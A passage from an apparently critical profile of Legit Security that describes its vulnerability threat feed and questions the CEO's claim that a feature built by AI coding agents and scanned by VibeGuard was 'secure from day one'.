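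Legit responded with a threat feed, which compares news of each flaw with what Legit knows about a customer's software. It returns one of four results: affected, not affected, potentially affected, or unknown. For the theatre's PDF package, it would return "affected" and show where the package is, who is responsible for it and whether anyone has already fixed it. The "unknown" category is sensible, because a false "not affected" could do more harm than no answer. But "not affected" is still only as reliable as Legit's inventory of the software, because the feed cannot find a vulnerable package in a project that nobody has connected to Legit.

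Caspi's engineers built the feed with AI coding agents, and VibeGuard scanned the code as the agents wrote it. He concluded that the feature was "secure from day one" and that it proved speed and security can go together. The post doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It doesn't give the number of days behind the "record time" in its title or the number of flaws VibeGuard caught. Because VibeGuard can't reveal the flaws it missed, an outside team's attempt to break into the finished feature would have been better evidence.

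Legit's post on the risks of AI-generated software had quoted Gartner's May 2025 advice to keep vibe-coded software out of production until the tools matured. Eight months after that advice, Caspi publicly recommended vibe coding for a security product, provided the right safeguards were in place.

His talks have covered topics similar to those in his posts. Besides the webcast with Tierney, he discussed ASPM in a SANS webcast with James Robinson, then deputy head of information security at Netskope, a Legit customer. In August 2026 the company advertised meetings with all three founders at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, where it was promoting VibeGuard 2.0.
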